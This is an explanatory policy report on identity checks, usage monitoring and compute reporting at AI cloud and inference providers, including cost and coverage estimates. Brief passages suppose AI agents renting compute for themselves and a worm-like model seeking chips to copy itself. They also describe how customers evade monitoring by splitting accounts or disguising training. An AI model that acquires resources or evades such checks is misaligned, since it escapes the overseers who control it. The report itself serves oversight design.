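# Know-your-customer checks and usage monitoring at AI compute and inference providers

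## The supply chain of AI use and the three kinds of check

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the procedures a company uses to establish who a customer is, and who owns the customer if it is a company, before or while serving them. The practice comes from banking, where banks use it mainly to catch money laundering. Since 2023 AI companies, researchers and governments have proposed extending it to businesses that sell access to AI, usually alongside two other measures: inspecting what customers ask AI models to do, and recording how much computing power they use. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule on the remote use of advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Foreign data centres will find it hard to comply without knowing their customers.

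Know-your-customer checks are awkward to transfer from banking to AI because a bank holds its customer's name, account and transactions itself. In AI, this information is usually split among different companies, some of which don't know who the others' customers are.

### One request, from the user to the chips

A paralegal might ask a contract-review program, the application, to summarise a lease. The firm that wrote the program, the application builder, runs the account she logs into and adds its own instructions to her question. The builder probably has no AI model of its own, so it uses an application programming interface (API), a connection by which one program calls another, to send the text to a company that runs a model.

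Requests may pass through a gateway, a service that takes them from many applications and sends them to many models. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* describes OpenRouter as a broker that resells access to hundreds of models, Vercel as a developer platform with one key and one bill, and Kong as software that a large company runs on its own systems. It is a short market note, and thin evidence for anything beyond these basic types. A broker adds another business between the customer and the model, while a gateway like Kong's adds no outside party because the customer operates it.

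The request then reaches the inference provider, the company that runs the model and sells its answers. The model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the provider loads onto specialised chips in a data centre. The provider may own those chips or rent them from a compute provider, usually a cloud company. The answer returns by the same route. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper of May 2023, describes much the same chain as five layers, from top to bottom: applications, APIs, trained models, the software that speeds up the models, and data centres.

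Each company in this chain deals directly only with its neighbours. The application builder has the paralegal's account and her question. The inference provider receives the question but may know only the builder's identity, not the paralegal's. The compute provider may know only the inference provider's identity.

The chain is often shorter. OpenAI and Anthropic train models and serve them through their own APIs. The explainer site Technically puts these APIs at the "most managed" end of a range of services, followed by large cloud platforms, independent inference services, and clouds that rent out bare chips. The independent services mostly host open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The market-research firm ABI Research lists two such hosts: DeepInfra, which offers more than 190 open-source models, and Novita AI, which offers more than 200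 models and focuses on open-source ones.

| Route to the model | Who built the model | Who runs it | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API (GPT-4 from OpenAI, 2023) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Microsoft's |
| Cloud resale (GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service) | OpenAI | Microsoft | Microsoft's |
| Independent host (an open-weight model at DeepInfra) | Whoever published the weights | DeepInfra | The host's own, or rented |
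| Rented chips (an open-weight model on a cloud server) | Whoever published the weights | The customer | A compute provider's |

The bottom row has no separate inference provider, so no one but the customer needs to read the prompts. In the row above it, the model's developer isn't part of the transaction and doesn't control who uses the model. A rule addressed to "the AI company" would apply to a different firm in almost every row.

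### Training and inference

An AI model is first trained and then used, and the computation involved in using it is called inference. During training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters using very large amounts of text, which takes many chips working together in one place. Microsoft says it built a single supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 graphics processors, for OpenAI's exclusive use in developing the GPT models. To serve GPT-4 to the public, Microsoft used data centres in several countries, which did not need the same highly specialised equipment.

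Early AI regulation targeted training because training was easy to find. Regulators measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) and set a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared these two instruments with the UK's emerging code of practice and found that none of the three attaches obligations to inference.

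That omission matters more as developers get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for the exchange, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective scale = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP falls below both thresholds. With ten thousand times the usual inference, it performs roughly like a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which is well above both. Ord cautions that in early 2025 many methods of spending extra inference stopped helping long before that point, though developers were quickly pushing the limit back. The extra computation also costs money each time, so this route past a threshold suits a rich organisation with a few important problems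 better than an individual. Ansari adds two other ways capability arises after training. Developers wrap models in software that gives them tools and memory, and they compress models until a consumer's computer can run them.

Misuse is a separate reason to pay attention to inference. Someone who wants help with an attack needs only answers from a model that somebody else has trained, and producing them takes far less compute than training. As a rough rule, a model performs two operations per parameter for every token (a word fragment) it processes. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to handle a conversation of 10,000 tokens, and it would take about 50 billion such conversations to equal one training run at the old American threshold. Monitoring set to detect training runs will therefore miss a single harmful conversation.

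Ansari observes that checks on training concern large, identifiable customers who commit to long-running jobs, whereas checks on inference must handle large numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs. Ord points out that regulators can use training thresholds to single out dangerous objects, but once inference counts, they have to judge dangerous uses, which is harder.

### From the bank counter to the data centre

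American banks follow rules administered by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* sets out four duties. A bank must identify its customers and verify their identities. When a company opens an account, the bank must do the same for anyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company and for an individual who controls it. The bank must also understand what the customer wants the account for, so that it can draw up a risk profile. Finally, it must keep monitoring the account to report suspicious transactions and keep customer information up to date. A 2026 ruling gives banks some relief from repeating the ownership check each time a company opens an account.

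Microsoft brought the idea into AI policy in May 2023, proposing that developers of powerful models should "know the cloud" on which they deploy, that cloud operators should in sensitive cases know the customers who use the model, and that the public should know when content comes from an AI. That October, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out a scheme for clouds that rent out enough computing power to train a leading model.

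Identity checks at cloud providers also have an older origin in efforts to stop hacking. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers and report large AI training runs. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) traces the proposal to an executive order of January 2021, and BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) describes the proposal's aim as detecting and preventing foreign malicious cyber activity. The first American draft therefore already combined two purposes, catching hackers who rent servers and tracking who trains large models, and these require different information about different customers.

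### Who, what and how much

Bankers use "KYC" loosely for the whole set of duties. In AI, these duties are worth separating because different companies handle different ones.

Identity verification is the part of KYC that establishes who the customer is, by checking a claimed identity against evidence such as a passport and a selfie for a person, or a company register entry for a business. Usage monitoring establishes what the customer is doing. Software, or sometimes a human reviewer, inspects the customer's prompts and the model's outputs. In compute reporting, the provider measures how much computation the customer uses and notifies an authority when the total passes a threshold. This is the least intrusive of the three checks. Egan and Heim point out that clouds already bill by the chip-hour and can convert the bill into FLOP without reading the customer's data.

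None of the three kinds of check is very effective alone. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, gives the example of a cybersecurity firm that uses AI to look for weaknesses in a bank's systems so that the bank can fix them. An unknown entity in North Korea might type the same words, and the provider could tell the two requests apart only by knowing who sent them. But a provider cannot learn from a customer's passport what that customer will ask for later. A provider that monitors usage without identifying its customers can close an account but cannot stop the same person from opening another.

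Not everyone agrees that the bundle is worth importing. Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* lists the assumptions behind any KYC mandate: some class of transactions carries a heightened risk of crime, other remedies are missing or inadequate, knowing more about the customer leads to timely and precise detection, and enforcement follows. The institute, which is sceptical of regulation in general, argues that these assumptions don't all hold for AI. Its best example is cyber work, where regulators would struggle to separate risky activity from routine activity and companies might avoid the field rather than submit to scrutiny. It also complains that nobody has properly tested heavier penalties or better-funded enforcement first. It accepts KYC in limited domains, such as early access to the most advanced systems.

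The objection about cyber work is a good one, since attackers and defenders ask for the same things. It is much weaker against compute reporting, where a number on the invoice determines which transactions are covered and few customers come near it. KYC therefore has to be justified separately for each check and each harm.

### The harms

Five harms come up in the argument over these checks. The most familiar are cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Egan and Heim feared in 2023 that advanced models could run sophisticated, automated cyberattacks and could let people without expertise design and obtain biological weapons. Both harms arise when someone uses a model, so the evidence is mostly in prompts and outputs, and compute reporting would miss much of it. Egan and Heim also acknowledged that some specialised models already raised concerns about biochemical weapons without needing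 much computing power.

Evasion of export controls works differently. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company can still use the chips by renting time on them in another country. The rule of November 2026 targets this practice. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence for covered chips if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. Access through an intermediary counts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may therefore have to look into their customers' customers. These checks concern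 who owns the customer and how much computing power it gets, not what the user types.

A customer can also copy a model without stealing its parameters, through distillation, which means sending the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Each question looks ordinary on its own, but the volume and pattern of the questions reveal the copying. A customer can hide both by spreading the questions over hundreds of accounts, unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong to the same customer.

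The fifth and most speculative harm is that AI agents, meaning models that act on their own over many steps, could rent computing power for themselves. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more chips to copy itself. They propose that compute providers make sure that whoever obtains computing power is a legitimate legal entity. That would stop an agent from signing up under an invented name, but not from working through an account its owner opened honestly. In that case, only a change in the pattern of use might reveal the agent.

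Different harms leave evidence at different layers of the chain, and no company sees all of it. Microsoft acknowledged in a 2023 paper that it had not settled who should collect and keep customer data in different situations. Anyone who designs a scheme has to settle this and decide which of the three checks, if any, each layer should carry out, from the application builder down to the owner of the chips.

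## Choosing which companies must do the checking

A law that requires customer checks must name the companies that carry them out. That choice affects what evidence the checker has, how many firms a regulator must supervise, who pays, and how easily a misuser can go elsewhere. Lawmakers could put the duty on the handful of companies that sell AI chips, on everyone who builds a chatbot, or on companies at any layer in between. They could also split it, so that one company identifies the customer and another monitors what the customer does.

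### What each company knows

The table describes a typical company at each layer, working only from its own records and systems. The count for compute providers draws on market data, and the others are order-of-magnitude guesses.

| Layer | Identity | Amount of compute | Content | Purpose | What it can stop | Rough number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The buyer, often a cloud company | Chips shipped, not their use | None | What the buyer declares | Future sales | A handful |
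| Compute provider | Its direct customer | Chip-hours per customer | Normally none on rented chips | Broad type of work, such as training | A customer's whole service | Dozens of sizeable firms; three take 61% of revenue |
| Inference provider | The account holder, often an application builder | Tokens per account | Prompts and outputs | What it can infer from the content | One answer, one account, or a builder's whole service | A few large developers and dozens of hosts or more |
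| Gateway or reseller | Its own customers | Requests per customer, across several models | Prompts and outputs, in passing | Little | An account's access to many models | Dozens or more |
| Application builder | The user's account | Its own application's use | What the user typed and received | The task it designed the program for | One user or one feature | Tens of thousands or more |
| End user | Their own | Their own | Everything | Everything | Only their own use | Hundreds of millions of people |

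Companies lower in the table know more about what their customers are trying to do, but there are many more of them. One small office could supervise every chip seller, but it would learn almost nothing about misuse.

Companies also differ in how precisely they can act. An inference provider can refuse to answer a single request. A compute provider that rents out bare chips can do little except cut off its customer. If that customer hosts models for 50,000 people, they all lose service because one of them misused it.

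Researchers have studied the compute row most closely. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what cloud providers could learn from the data they already hold for billing and running their hardware. They concluded that a provider can probably tell a large training run from large-scale inference and measure the computation each uses. It cannot verify finer details, such as what data went into the training, without access to the customer's code and data. The paper's definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, so its case for checks by cloud providers doesn't automatically extend to those services.

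### How few is a few

Three companies hold 61 percent of the cloud computing market. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon held 26 percent of a $167.7 billion market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to figures from the research firm Synergy reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives shares from the same data for five smaller providers: Oracle and Alibaba with 4 percent each, SpaceX/xAI with 3, and CoreWeave and Anthropic with 2 each. Requiring all eight to do the checking would cover about 76 percent of the market by revenue.

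The rest of the market is growing more varied. In the second quarter the big three had 63 percent, and ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) reports that nine "neoclouds", newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips, ranked among the world's 40 largest providers. These market shares also include clouds rented to run websites and databases, and Synergy attributes only about a third of the market to AI services. The neoclouds probably have a larger share of rented AI chips than of total cloud revenue, so a list of firms based on general cloud rankings could miss some of the companies that matter most.

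Two of the eight, xAI and Anthropic, are better known as model developers. A statute that gave one set of duties to "clouds" and another to "AI developers" would impose both sets on them, unless its drafters defined the duties by activity.

Reliable figures for model serving are harder to find. The same model may be sold by its developer, two clouds and several gateways, and private companies rarely disclose how much they serve. The number of companies that host open-weight models is also uncertain, and it can change quickly because a new host needs only rented chips and a downloaded copy of a model. A regulator that wanted to cover the ten largest inference providers would first have to identify them.

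### The case for a few large providers

Supporters of a narrow duty argue first that it is easier to supervise. Heim and colleagues point out that one compute provider typically serves several AI firms and can identify the customers that deserve attention by how much compute they use. Banks play a similar role under KYC rules, but far fewer companies can host the most advanced AI than can open a bank account. An agency with 50 inspectors who each complete 25 inspections a year could inspect ten providers as often as it liked, but would need 80 years to visit 100,000 application builders once.

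Large providers also have most of what they need to do the checking. They know who pays the bill and how many chip-hours it covers, and they have staff and software for dealing with fraud. They can cut off a customer who breaks the rules faster than a regulator acting alone could. For these reasons, Heim and colleagues assign them four roles, from securing models to enforcing rules, and cite precedents in other industries. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and some countries require telecommunications companies to keep records of what their customers do.

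The last argument is that a narrow duty spares small firms. This holds for the scheme that Heim and colleagues have in mind, which concerns customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The argument is much weaker for a scheme meant to detect misuse, which has to cover small accounts because someone looking for help with a cyberattack may spend only a few dollars on a model. Such a scheme might still exempt small providers, but every small customer of a large provider would have to show identification.

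The main supporters of this approach are compute governance researchers, including Egan and Heim, and Microsoft, which backed customer checks at cloud providers in 2023. Microsoft has a stake, since it would be one of the few companies doing the checking. Large cloud providers also have close ties to the developers they would be checking. Heim and colleagues note OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google, and they insist that no company should escape checks by calling its use of its own chips "internal". Even under that rule, a cloud provider would have a commercial reason to be more lenient with a partner than with the partner's rivals. A scheme that relies on a few large providers therefore needs someone to oversee them, which is at least feasible when there are only ten.

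### What a large provider misses

The main objection is that a large provider doesn't know its customer's customers, whether the provider is a cloud serving an open-weight host or an inference provider serving an application builder. Contracts or laws can require the customer to share information about its own customers, but the provider can't easily check whether the customer is being honest.

Ansari rated twenty ways of governing inference and found that fifteen build on technology already in commercial use at major providers. That finding assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has low or medium capabilities. None of the twenty was adequate against a state-level actor running the model itself. He also warns that rules confined to the largest clouds would leave the use of open-weight models elsewhere ungoverned. This supports requiring more companies to do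 the checking, though each added company makes the rules harder to enforce.

A related objection is that application builders understand the purpose of a request better than anyone upstream. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) make a careful version of this objection in *Position*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They say that most applications add nothing important to the capabilities of the underlying model, and that special safety duties for their builders may be neither feasible nor useful. But some applications add a great deal. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combines a language model with tools for browsing and debugging code, discovered a previously unknown software vulnerability. *Position* argues that a builder who adds that much capability is best placed to take at least some responsibility for the risk, but concedes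 that it is difficult to identify these builders among the many in business.

Builders do know more, but mostly about honest users. If a defender and an attacker type the same words, a company that sells security-testing software would recognise the defender as a client with a contract. It would never meet the attacker, who has no reason to use its product and can open an account directly with an inference provider. The builder's knowledge is therefore more useful for clearing honest users than for finding attackers. Clearing honest users still helps, because false alarms are a large part of the burden of any monitoring scheme.

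An application builder may also be the attacker. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate system on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in autumn 2025. No duty on application builders would have helped, since the group was very unlikely to report itself. Anyone with an API key can become an application builder in an afternoon, so a scheme that relies only on builders fails against the people it is meant to stop. Rules for builders make more sense as an addition to upstream checks. Ansari cites Williams and colleagues, who take roughly this position. They argue that voluntary guidance for downstream developers and obligations on upstream developers should come before direct regulation of downstream developers.

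Goemans and colleagues think that a cloud provider that serves the model itself could run software that keeps and inspects logs only after strong signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. For customers who rent chips and run their own models, reading content might require advances in confidential computing, hardware that keeps data private even from the cloud provider. Even with those advances, they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Providers can watch for unusual amounts of inference without reading content, but an attacker's use may not stand out from that of an ordinary heavy customer.

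### Whether the duty protects incumbents

Critics also fear that checks would protect dominant companies. The Cato Institute argues that understaffed agencies would avoid difficult foreign cases and pursue startups, which compliance costs burden more than incumbents. Goemans and colleagues have a similar worry about licensing AI companies. Heim and colleagues expect their own proposal to have only a limited effect on competition because it covers so few providers and customers.

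These positions concern different rules, so they conflict less than they seem to. If every provider must run the same compliance programme, the cost is negligible for a large provider but can be heavy for a small one. Amazon's cloud business was earning revenue at a rate of $184 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so a programme costing $20 million would take about 0.01 percent of it. The same programme would take half the revenue of a host earning $40 million a year. A duty that applies only above a certain size instead puts the cost on incumbents and exempts their small competitors.

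A size threshold has problems too. A growing company may stop short of it, or sell itself to a larger one that already has a compliance department. Misusers can also move to the exempt firms. The Cato Institute describes a similar problem in banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people split their deposits into smaller ones, and Congress had to make the splitting itself a crime. A customer of AI services can split work among accounts and providers more easily. Ten large providers could perhaps catch this by comparing records, at some loss of privacy, but they couldn't see activity at the exempt firms.

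Requiring companies to check customers can entrench those companies for reasons that have little to do with compliance costs. Companies that must verify everyone else's customers learn who those customers are and gain a legal reason to refuse service to a rival. Governments also gain a short list of companies to pressure. A size threshold makes these dangers worse because fewer companies do the checking.

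### An illustrative estimate of coverage

A simple calculation shows how much depends on people staying with a checked provider. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

coverage = share of would-be misusers who start at a checked provider × share who stay × chance of detection

Suppose 90 percent of the customers the checks are meant to catch start at a checked provider, 60 percent of those stay once the checks begin, and the provider detects half of those who stay. Coverage, the share of all such customers detected, is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27 percent. If only 20 percent stay, coverage falls to 9 percent.

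| Illustrative case | Start | Stay | Detection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks at large providers | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Most misusers leave | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Most leave, detection is perfect | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Application builders check as well | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 35% |
| Builders check as well, and more misusers leave | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 26% |

Even perfect detection can't make up for too many misusers leaving. The last two rows add a check by application builders that catches 30 percent of the misusers whom the provider missed, which raises detection from 0.5 to 0.65. The two checks together catch more misusers than the provider's check alone, unless the extra check drives so many away that the share who stay falls below about 46 percent.

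The opening figure of 90 percent may be too high. If misusers were spread across providers in proportion to cloud revenue, checks at the eight largest clouds would reach only 76 percent of them. But many people try a well-known chatbot first, and the chatbot market may be more concentrated than the cloud market.

The formula's most serious omission is what happens to the people who leave. It counts them as complete failures, although someone who gives up a leading model for a weaker one may do less harm. Adding this requires one more number, the fraction of the harm that disappears when a misuser has to fall back on something else:

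harm avoided = start × [stay × detection + (1 − stay) × fraction lost by falling back]

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that all misusers are equally dangerous and that detection always comes in time. If switching to a worse, unchecked model removes half the harm a misuser would do, the scheme avoids 45 percent of the harm whether 60 percent or 20 percent of misusers stay with the checked providers. The share who stay makes no difference in this case because driving a misuser to a worse model does as much good on average as trying to catch them. If the unchecked model is nearly as good and switching removes only a tenth of the harm, the scheme avoids 31 percent when 60 percent stay and 16 percent when 20 percent stay. The case for checking a few large providers therefore depends heavily on how far their models stay ahead of those that anyone can run unchecked.

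Other omissions make the 27 percent figure look too good. Skilled attackers are both more likely to leave and harder to detect, so the three factors aren't independent, and the misusers caught will tend to be amateurs. If one competent group could do more damage than a thousand amateurs, the number of people caught is a poor measure of safety. Detection may also come after the damage. The formula leaves out a benefit of the scheme, since some people will never try because they would have to show a passport. It also leaves out the harm to honest users whom the scheme wrongly flags or puts off.

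### An illustrative estimate of cost

The case for having large providers do the checking is clearer on cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten of them each spend $20 million a year on compliance, plus $2 for each of the 50 million customers they verify between them. The total is $300 million. If 100,000 application builders each had to spend $50,000 instead, the total would be $5 billion, nearly seventeen times as much. The totals would match only if each builder spent $3,000, which might pay for an off-the-shelf identity service but hardly for anyone to review suspicious conversations.

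The two sums don't cover quite the same checks, because a builder's $50,000 might include users who have accounts only with the builder and whom a large provider never identifies. If the ten providers had to verify another 450 million such people at $2 each, their total would rise to $1.2 billion. That is still less than a quarter of the builders' bill, but the ten providers would then hold identity records on half a billion people.

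Experience in banking suggests that the low figure could be far too low. The Cato Institute estimates that the American bank-reporting system cost $59 billion in a single year, or about $2,100 for each of the 28 million reports banks filed. The Internal Revenue Service opened 275 investigations from those reports, but other agencies use them too, so that number understates their value. The institute is also arguing against the system. If the ten AI providers reported one customer in a hundred, 500,000 reports would cost around $1 billion at the same rate, more than three times the whole original estimate. The comparison is crude because it attributes everything banks spend on compliance to the reports, but it shows that reading alerts may cost more than checking passports.

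Displacement also raises the cost of catching each misuser. If the providers spend the same $300 million while coverage falls from 27 to 9 percent, that cost triples.

### Age checks at the app store

American states have faced a similar choice about children online. Laws on pornography require the websites that publish it to check visitors' ages, and the Supreme Court upheld one such requirement in 2025. Several states have since moved the check to a layer that serves many applications.

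Texas did so with its App Store Accountability Act (Senate Bill 2420). Mondaq's *Back On The App-eal* (2026) explains that an app store must place each user in one of four age bands when the user opens an account. The store must also link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent for each download or purchase. The law has no size threshold. It also covers app developers, who must give their apps age ratings and delete age data after using it for verification.

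Four more states have laws that take effect in 2027, according to Legal 500's *The Reach Of State App Store Accountability Laws Expands In 2027* (2026). Alabama, Louisiana and Utah broadly follow the Texas model. California's law places duties on the operating system provider, which must ask for age information when someone creates an account and then offer apps a signal that reveals only the user's age band. California doesn't require parental consent.

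A federal judge, Robert Pitman, blocked the Texas law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, according to *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026). He compared it to making every bookstore check the age of every customer at the door. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals let Texas enforce the law, and on 6 July the Supreme Court declined to intervene. *5th Circ. Hints Texas App Age-Check Law Needs More Review* (Brewer, 2026) describes a hearing, reported on 4 August, at which the appeal judges asked whether Pitman should have examined the law "provision by provision". In mid-November the law was in force, and its constitutionality was still in dispute.

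The appeal court's reasoning could matter for AI. The court treated app stores as places of commerce, where users give their data in exchange even for free apps, and therefore applied a more lenient test than Pitman had. Goldman (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, objects that many apps come from charities, schools or governments and collect no data. He also points out that the law restricts entry to the store before the user has seen any offer. Goldman opposes all mandatory online age checks, but his point about timing is strong. A law that required identification before anyone could use a chatbot would raise the same question of whether the state is regulating a sale or access to speech.

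One advantage of checking upstream, as in the California model, is that a single company establishes a fact once and thousands of others receive only the part they need. An inference provider or gateway could similarly tell an application that a user has passed a check without handing over the user's passport. Smaller firms would still have work to do, however. Under the Texas-style laws, developers still have to rate their apps and receive the stores' signals, and other privacy laws may apply to them once they know that a user is a child.

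Utah's app store law shows the risk of leaving gaps. It originally dealt mainly with downloads from a store, and legislators have since extended it to apps already installed on a new phone, as Mondaq's *Effort To Invalidate Original Utah App Store Act Voluntarily Dismissed* (2026) reports. They also weakened it. The main duties now begin on 6 May 2027, and Mondaq's *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)* (2026) notes that the state's attorney general can no longer enforce them, which leaves parents to sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. After these changes, an industry group dropped its court challenge to the law.

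The parallel with AI fails in two ways. An app store deals directly with the person using the phone, so it is more like a company with its own chatbot than a cloud provider several steps from the user. Age is also a simple fact that one company can pass to another, whereas a harmful purpose can appear halfway through a conversation, too late to be included in a signal sent when the account was opened.

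## Customer checks and compute reports at cloud providers

A cloud company that rents out chips can't normally read its customers' prompts, but it has a contract with each customer and measures the use of every chip. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal relies on both. The US government would set a threshold for total computing operations, and compute providers would have to identify customers who might cross it. Providers would also keep records, look for fraud and report anyone who matched a government profile of a high-risk customer. The government would revise the threshold as developers learned to train models with less computation. The proposal covers only model development. Egan and Heim exclude inference in a footnote, but add that governments might later oversee the computing power used to run models as well.

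Congress was then considering a blunter measure, a bill to bar customers in China and Macau from using restricted chips remotely. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban. A cloud provider can switch off a rented chip at any moment and knows how much the customer has used, whereas the United States can't recall an exported chip, and the buyer can combine it with others. They also feared that a ban would lose American clouds business and push Chinese developers towards their own chips or other suppliers. Their argument depends on the provider knowing who its customer really is, which is the hardest part of the scheme to get right.

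### From application to suspension

Suppose a start-up registered in Singapore asks an American cloud provider for 25,000 advanced chips for four months. The provider asks for the company's registration number, its directors, its bank details and an identity document for the person who signs the contract. It compares these with the company register, then traces the owners. It finds that a Cayman Islands holding company owns 60 percent of the start-up, and that a company in Shenzhen owns the holding company. A provider that checked only the Singapore address, or stopped at the first owner, would miss the Chinese parent.

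Ownership tests with a fixed percentage can be evaded. Four allied investors with 24 percent each would hold 96 percent of a company, yet none would meet the 25 percent test that American banks apply. Banks also look for an individual who controls the company, but a register does not show control through a private agreement. The cloud provider then has to rely on documents that the customer supplies.

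Next, the provider screens the names it has found against government lists. The most relevant American list is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive certain American goods only under a licence. Egan and Heim suggested restricting listed companies' purchases of above-threshold computing power. Screening costs little and works well against known companies. A company formed last month won't be on any list, so the provider has to look for its owners first.

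Once the chips are running, the provider adds up chip-hours and converts them into operations. At a typical efficiency, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the former US reporting threshold, after about 117 days. If the provider warned the authority at 80 percent of the threshold, it would do so on day 94, leaving 23 days to act. The provider can estimate the total from the contract before the work starts if a customer reserves 25,000 chips for four months. The running count is still useful for catching a customer who starts small and keeps adding chips.

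The report can be short, covering only who the customer is, who owns it, how much compute it has used and where the chips are. If the authority finds a violation, or the provider's own rules require it, the provider suspends the account. Suspension stops further work on that account, but developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a customer suspended on day 94 might already have downloaded the copy from day 93. It could resume training at another provider, which would count its usage from zero unless the two companies compared records.

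### Four roles for one provider

Heim and colleagues sort these tasks into four roles for compute providers. A securer protects buildings, networks and the customer's model against theft or attack. A record keeper stores high-level information about who used how much computing power. A verifier checks claims about the customer and the work, and an enforcer limits or refuses service.

Developers benefit directly when a cloud provider keeps their models safe. Record keeping mainly helps policymakers, who learn how much computing power companies are using, and investigators, who can connect a rented server to a real person or company after an incident.

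Verification may be the most valuable of the four for a regulator that already requires developers to report on themselves. A developer that trains a very large model has reasons to understate how much computation it used, especially if a higher figure brings safety duties. The provider has a separate record of the chip-hours, so a regulator that received both could check one against the other, as a tax office checks an employee's return against the employer's payroll. This check is less reliable where the developer and the provider belong to the same group or are close partners.

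Some of the roles conflict. A securer promises to keep the customer's code and data private, while a verifier wants to know more about them. Without access to them, for example, a provider can't confirm that the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but the technology needs more research.

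Enforcement is the riskiest role to hand to a private company. Heim and colleagues' examples range from refusing to run an unlicensed model to shutting down a system that spreads itself like a computer worm. They point out that some laws already require cloud companies to detect and report images of child sexual abuse. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because companies find many of those images by matching files against a database of known ones, and no comparable database exists for dangerous training runs.

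### Telling training from inference

A scheme that covers only training needs a way to distinguish training runs from other heavy uses of chips. A provider can try to do this with metadata, the technical records it collects while running its hardware. These records show how many chips a job uses, how long it runs, how much power it draws and how much data moves between machines. The provider can collect all of this without opening the customer's files.

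When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips work on one job and exchange results frequently, so traffic between them is heavy and regular, and little of it leaves the building. Power use stays high for weeks, apart from short dips while the system saves a copy of the model. When a company serves a model to the public, the chips usually work in smaller groups that exchange little data with each other. Requests arrive from outside, and the load rises and falls with users' daily activity.

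These patterns distinguish training from inference in typical cases, but some jobs are harder to classify. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and the developer's software adjusts the model according to their scores. Parts of such a job resemble inference because it spends much of its time generating text. Conversely, running a finished model over millions of stored documents can look like training because the load is steady and there are no outside requests.

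Heim and colleagues judge that providers can probably tell training from inference, but they don't report a measured success rate. They list resistance to evasion among the problems still to solve. A customer could disguise training by adding meaningless outside traffic, varying the load or pausing the job at intervals, all of which waste expensive chip time. If disguise made a $100 million training run 20 percent longer, it would add roughly $20 million to the bill. Some companies would refuse to pay that, but a government might be willing to.

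False alarms are easier to control if the provider filters out jobs that use less compute before classifying the rest. In a hypothetical example, a cloud runs 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are large training runs. A classifier that recognises 95 percent of the training runs and wrongly flags 2 percent of other jobs would produce 19 correct alerts and about 200 false ones. If the provider first discarded all but the 100 largest jobs, and these included the 20 training runs, the same classifier would produce 19 correct alerts and one or two false ones. A mediocre classifier is therefore usable with a high compute threshold, but would produce too many false alerts with a low one.

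### Counting the operations

The provider can estimate a customer's total with one multiplication:

operations = peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. An H100 has a peak of about 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. If a customer runs 1,000 of them at 40 percent utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the total is:

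9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

That is 1 percent of a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. The customer would need about eight years at this rate to reach it.

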